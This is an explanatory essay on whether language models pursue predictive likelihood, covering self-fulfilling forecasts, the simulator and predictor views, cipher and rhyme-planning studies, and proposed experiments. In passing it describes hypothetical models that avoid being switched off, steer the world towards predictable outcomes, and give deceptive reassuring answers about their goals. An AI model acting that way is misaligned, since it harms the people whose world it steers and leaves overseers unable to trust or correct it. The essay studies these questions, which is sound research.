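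This argument concerns what training reinforces, but a network can behave unexpectedly in situations that training never covered. *Conditioning Predictive Models* makes this point about a model's influence on the world. The model's predictions never affected its training text, so training didn't reinforce taking such effects into account. But the text also contained no case in which a prediction would be expected to affect the outcome and didn't, so training didn't reinforce ignoring such effects either.

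### What a pursuer of likelihood would do

A model could pursue likelihood in two ways. It could try to keep its total loss low over everything it will be asked to predict. Such a model would steer a story towards an easily predicted refrain, and it might also have reasons to improve its own abilities or avoid being switched off, since both would help it predict more text well. Alternatively, it could try to minimise the loss on the current prediction alone. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls a predictor myopic if it makes each output the best prediction it can, without regard to later ones.

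On ordinary text, a myopic pursuer would give the same answers as a model with no goal. The two would differ only if a prediction could influence its own outcome. The paper's example is a model that forecasts share prices for people who trade on its forecasts. A forecast of a fall can cause a sell-off that makes the price fall.

Suppose that publishing a 90% chance of a sell-off makes the chance 90%, and publishing 40% makes it 40%. Both forecasts are accurate once published, but the 90% forecast has an expected loss of 0.47 bits and the 40% forecast 0.97. A model that myopically pursued likelihood and understood its influence on the outcome would publish 90%. The paper regards this as dangerous because it pushes the world towards whatever is easiest to predict, and gives the example that dead humans are easier to predict than live ones.

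If a model steered towards text that is predictable over the long run, its samples should be more predictable than human writing. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2's plain samples were much less predictable than human text, as we would expect from small errors in its probabilities. The samples also ended in repetition no more often than human text did, so the loops that greedy decoding produces are not a sign that the model was steering towards predictable text. But GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and its errors could have hidden a weak tendency to do so.

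### Conditions that could create the incentive

The fixed-text argument fails when the training score depends on what the model produces. For example, an adversarial image generator's loss depends only on the pictures it makes, so a generator that draws hands badly can lower its loss by posing its figures with their hands hidden. A model trained on the likelihood of a fixed set of pictures can't do this, because its loss covers every picture in the set, including those that show hands.

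Reinforcement learning on complete answers also scores the model's own text, but it usually rewards something other than predictability. A third case occurs after training, when people feed a model's output back to it as part of a longer task. Training does not reward the model for exploiting this feedback, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that a model with goals of its own might choose early outputs that make later ones easier to predict.

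Language models now influence the text used to pre-train later models. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes a hypothetical chatbot that finds a good way to explain a mathematical formula. People learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, which become training text for the next model. If that model arrives at the computation that produced the explanation, training reinforces it because it now predicts real text. Over several generations, training could favour computations that shift the world's writing toward what they produce, even if every model is trained only to predict text.

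This loop is possible, but it would only weakly train models to pursue likelihood. The corpus is fixed within any one training run, so training rewards a model for matching the explanation but not for having spread it. The reinforcement is also the same whether the explanation first came from a model or a human textbook. The loop selects for influence on later text, which may or may not make that text more predictable. The effect would be stronger if developers trained each model mainly on its predecessor's output, or kept updating a model on its own recent conversations.

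### Simulators and predictors

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed that a base model is more like a law of physics than an agent. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators* reports that the idea remains influential in discussions of base models. On this view, the text so far is like the state of a small world, and the model is the rule that moves this world forward one token at a time. The rule has no goals of its own, even when it generates characters who do. The same model will write both a villain plotting a robbery and the detective who stops him.

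Janus calls the model a simulator and the things it generates simulacra. This distinction matters when a base model gives a wrong answer, because the error may belong only to the simulacrum. The prompt may have looked like the work of somebody who would get it wrong. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators* explains that Janus was objecting to the early papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which relied heavily on tests with one correct answer.

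It follows that a model trained to predict can generate agents with any goal, and with any level of skill up to the model's own limits. This claim is called the prediction orthogonality thesis, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* finds it basically right. Lowering the loss makes the model better at predicting clumsy and aimless people as well as skilful ones, so it needn't make the model itself more of an agent.

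Some users describe a base model as an agent whose only desire is to play roles convincingly. Supporters of Janus's simulator view reply that there is no evidence for such an agent behind the roles. They argue that it should want easier roles and more chances to play them, and pre-training doesn't reward seeking either. This is a fair objection to the description, but the simulator view assumes that the network has no hidden goal of its own, so it can't also serve as evidence that there is none.

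A different objection is that models are predictors, as in the title of Yudkowsky's essay "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators", and that predicting a process is different from simulating it. The essay uses the example of a page that lists products followed by their prime factors. The page's author started with the factors and multiplied them, but the model is given the product first, so simulating the author's steps in order wouldn't help it predict the factors. More generally, a network can solve part of a prediction problem by methods unrelated to how the text was produced.

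Defenders answer that "simulation" describes the generating loop, not what happens inside the network. Weather forecasting has a similar distinction. One kind of program divides the atmosphere into cells and computes the physics of each, while another learns from past weather maps to predict tomorrow's map directly. Repeatedly feeding the second program its own predictions also produces a simulated future, though the program contains no explicit physics. On this reading, the two sides largely agree about the model and disagree about the word "simulation". The disagreement becomes substantive when somebody infers from the word "simulator" that the network contains a detailed working copy of a person.

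*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a language model as a predictive model of the world. It compares the training corpus to footage from a camera, where the camera is the whole process by which events lead to writing that somebody then collects and filters. To predict the footage, the model has to infer the hidden state of the world from the visible part. A prompt acts as observed footage, which the model continues in the way that fits the world it has inferred.

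The paper argues that a highly capable model would do more than imitate one author at a time, because what people write depends on their surroundings. For example, a war correspondent's next sentence depends on the war. The paper predicts that the model will represent an author's immediate circumstances in more detail than distant events, which improve the prediction less.

A pure predictor of this kind would never take over computers to improve its forecasts, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so. The paper presents this description as a plausible hypothesis about the models of its time, alongside others, such as that they are loose collections of heuristics. The planetary model that Vafa and colleagues examined predicted orbits extremely well without using the quantities that determine them, so good predictions alone don't establish that a network contains a model of the world.

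### The word "just"

People who say that a language model is "just a next-token predictor" usually mean that this describes everything it does. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that by the same reasoning one could call it "just a number cruncher", since its computation consists entirely of arithmetic. They think nobody says this because the developers trained the arithmetic to predict tokens, and the purpose of the training is more informative than the arithmetic.

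They also compare the "just" view to the idea that natural selection acts only on genes. Biologists who rejected that idea distinguished the things that are copied in reproduction, such as genes, from the things that interact with the world, such as organisms. Describing only the copying leaves out why some organisms survive. Similarly, describing how a model adds one token at a time leaves out the relations among tokens that make a paragraph an answer to a question.

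The comparison works as a point about explanation, but it is less informative about whether the model pursues likelihood. Grzankowski and colleagues make that question less clear by describing next-token training as reinforcement learning, in which a model picks a response and becomes more likely to repeat it if it succeeds. In pre-training, the model doesn't pick a response, and the update depends on the real token, regardless of which token the model would have produced.

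Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) argues that the view of language models as "just" next-token predictors confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. At a level below evolution, the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors, a process many neuroscientists regard as central to how the brain works. Alexander compares this to next-token training and says that people are next-sensation predictors in the same sense that language models are next-token predictors. In his view, neither process determines what a thought is like from the inside.

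His best evidence concerns a task that is itself next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude predicts line breaks in text of fixed width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. It represents the count as a position along a twisted curve in a six-dimensional space, and it compares the count with the line width by rotating such curves. Training to reduce prediction error produced this geometric mechanism, but nothing in the mechanism resembles a person wondering which token is most probable.

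Alexander's argument shows that being trained to predict doesn't imply being unable to think, but the comparison with evolution is loose. Evolution acts on genes, which then build a brain that learns for a lifetime, whereas pre-training adjusts the model's parameters directly after every batch of text. It is therefore easier to explain why animals would pursue something other than what evolution selected for than why models would pursue something other than likelihood. The line-break study examines one small mechanism, so finding no pursuit of likelihood there doesn't rule it out elsewhere in the network.

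### Where the objective leaves a mark

A model can carry traces of its training even if it pursues nothing. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues looked for such traces in tasks where probability should make no difference. One task was to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The correct answer depends only on the coded message, however improbable the decoded words are. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable.

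When its decoding is uncertain, the model shifts towards more common wording. Suppose the decoding favours the correct answer over one rival by 20 to 1. If the two are equally common in English, combining this evidence with their frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 20/21, or 95%. If the rival is 100 times more common, the correct answer gets only 20/120, or 17%.

In a follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024 and had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It did far better than earlier models, but its accuracy on the same kind of cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also wrote more reasoning when the answer was improbable. Training on rewards had reduced the errors, but accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was. Both models are now old, and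 newer ones may make few mistakes on a cipher this simple.

Uneven learning explains these results better than the view, sometimes drawn from them, that a language model pursues probable text. The coded message fully determines the answer, so the best possible predictor would give the correct answer a probability close to one, however strange the words. Drifting towards a familiar phrase is therefore a mistake by the standard of likelihood. The model makes it because improbable answers to ciphers are rare in the training text, so errors on them added almost nothing to the loss. The training objective affected how well the model learned each kind of case, which is compatible with the model having no objective of its own.

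### Planning a rhyme

A model that chose each word with no regard for what follows would often fail to finish a rhyming couplet. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how a version of Claude writes couplets. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and its second line ended in "rabbit". Internal signals for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second.

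The researchers then changed these signals directly. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they put in a signal for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The signals therefore influenced the whole line and were more than a by-product of reading the first line. The model still produced its line one token at a time, but it had already selected the word the line would end with.

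This is consistent with the finding that training does not reward a prediction for its effect on later text, because a transformer computes more than its predictions. At each position i, it also produces internal results hᵢ, which are lists of numbers that computations at later positions can use. The loss on a later token depends on hᵢ, so the gradient from that token also trains the computation of hᵢ.

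Suppose the second line of a couplet has seven tokens. If the model represents possible rhymes internally at the end of the first line, that representation can improve its predictions of all seven tokens, and the errors on all seven help train it. The output probabilities at the same position appear in only one term of the loss. Training therefore rewards the model for preparing to predict the later text that the poet actually wrote, but not for changing that text to make it easier to predict.

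Planning also helps a model predict the next token. A poet who intends to end a line on "rabbit" will choose earlier words that lead there, so a model that has predicted the ending can predict those words better. It learns to plan because the people who wrote its training text planned. During generation, the plan steers the text towards a rhyme, which is the goal of the writer the model has learned to predict. A model that pursued likelihood would aim for a rhyme only where it made the text easier to predict.

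The model in this experiment was an assistant, so some of its planning may have come from training after pretraining. A base model could also learn to plan, because gradients from later tokens reach earlier positions, but the experiment didn't test one.

### Assistants

Reward training can reinforce a model's early choices for what they lead to. Some users have informally reported a change in behaviour that fits this. When asked for a poem that doesn't rhyme, old base models would usually write one and then drift into some other kind of text. Chat models often began without rhyme but slid back into it, as though returning to a style that human raters had liked. Newer base models may also slide back into rhyme, by imitation, because they were trained on so much chatbot output.

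It is harder to say what an assistant pursues. It may still be a predictor, with reward training having only narrowed down which character it predicts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls this the conditioning hypothesis and describes it as highly uncertain. The hypothesis is closely related to Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading of reinforcement learning. If it is right, an assistant's helpfulness is a trait of the character the model predicts, just as persistence can be a trait of a detective in a story the model writes. If it is wrong, training may have given the network a goal that remains whichever character is speaking.

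The paper suggests looking for a prompt that makes the base model do whatever the assistant can do. If such a prompt always exists, reward training has probably selected among behaviours the base model could already produce. Failing to find one would prove less, because there are far too many prompts to try them all. The paper also suggests training with different rewards, including random ones, to see whether signs of agency come from the particular reward or from the method.

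### Observations that would separate the positions

Asking a model about its goals is the easiest test but among the least informative. *Conditioning Predictive Models* lists questions such as what the model would do if people wanted to shut it down, whether it wants money, and whether it would like a better model of some part of the world. But a predictor will also give an ambitious answer if the prompt suggests an ambitious speaker. The paper proposes comparing the model's answers with people's, since a model that seemed much more driven than any human would be harder to explain as an imitation of one. It adds that a deceptive model could give reassuring answers.

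Tests that change the predictability of text would be more direct. An experimenter could train models on artificial stories like the one with the conversation and the refrain, always keeping the branches at 60% and 40% but varying how predictable each one is. The experimenter could then ask a model for a forecast that affects its own outcome, as in the sell-off example. The main positions make different predictions:

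| What the trained model is | Choice of branch | Forecast that affects its own outcome | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A predictor or simulator with no goal of its own | Keeps the training frequencies | No general preference for the more certain outcome | Nothing estimates the loss and uses it to select outputs |
| A myopic pursuer of likelihood | Keeps the training frequencies | Favours the more certain outcome | An estimate of the current loss selects each output |
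| A long-run pursuer of likelihood | Shifts towards the more predictable branch | Favours the more certain outcome | An estimate of the loss on later text selects outputs |

The experimenter would have to sample at random and compare many models, because greedy decoding and ordinary learning errors can also favour one branch. The last column matters most, since a network could pass the behavioural tests by accident. If researchers found an internal estimate of the loss, they would also have to change it, as they did with the rhymes, and see whether the model's choices changed with it.

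These tests cannot distinguish a predictive model of the world from a large collection of learned patterns, because neither pursues anything. To tell them apart, *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests altering a passage that the model has seen in training. For example, one could change the number of dimensions of space to seven in a page from a textbook on electromagnetism. A model that relies on stored patterns might continue as the original page did. One that inferred the page was from a work of fiction might continue with a story, and one that could apply the physics to seven dimensions might derive the correct equations.
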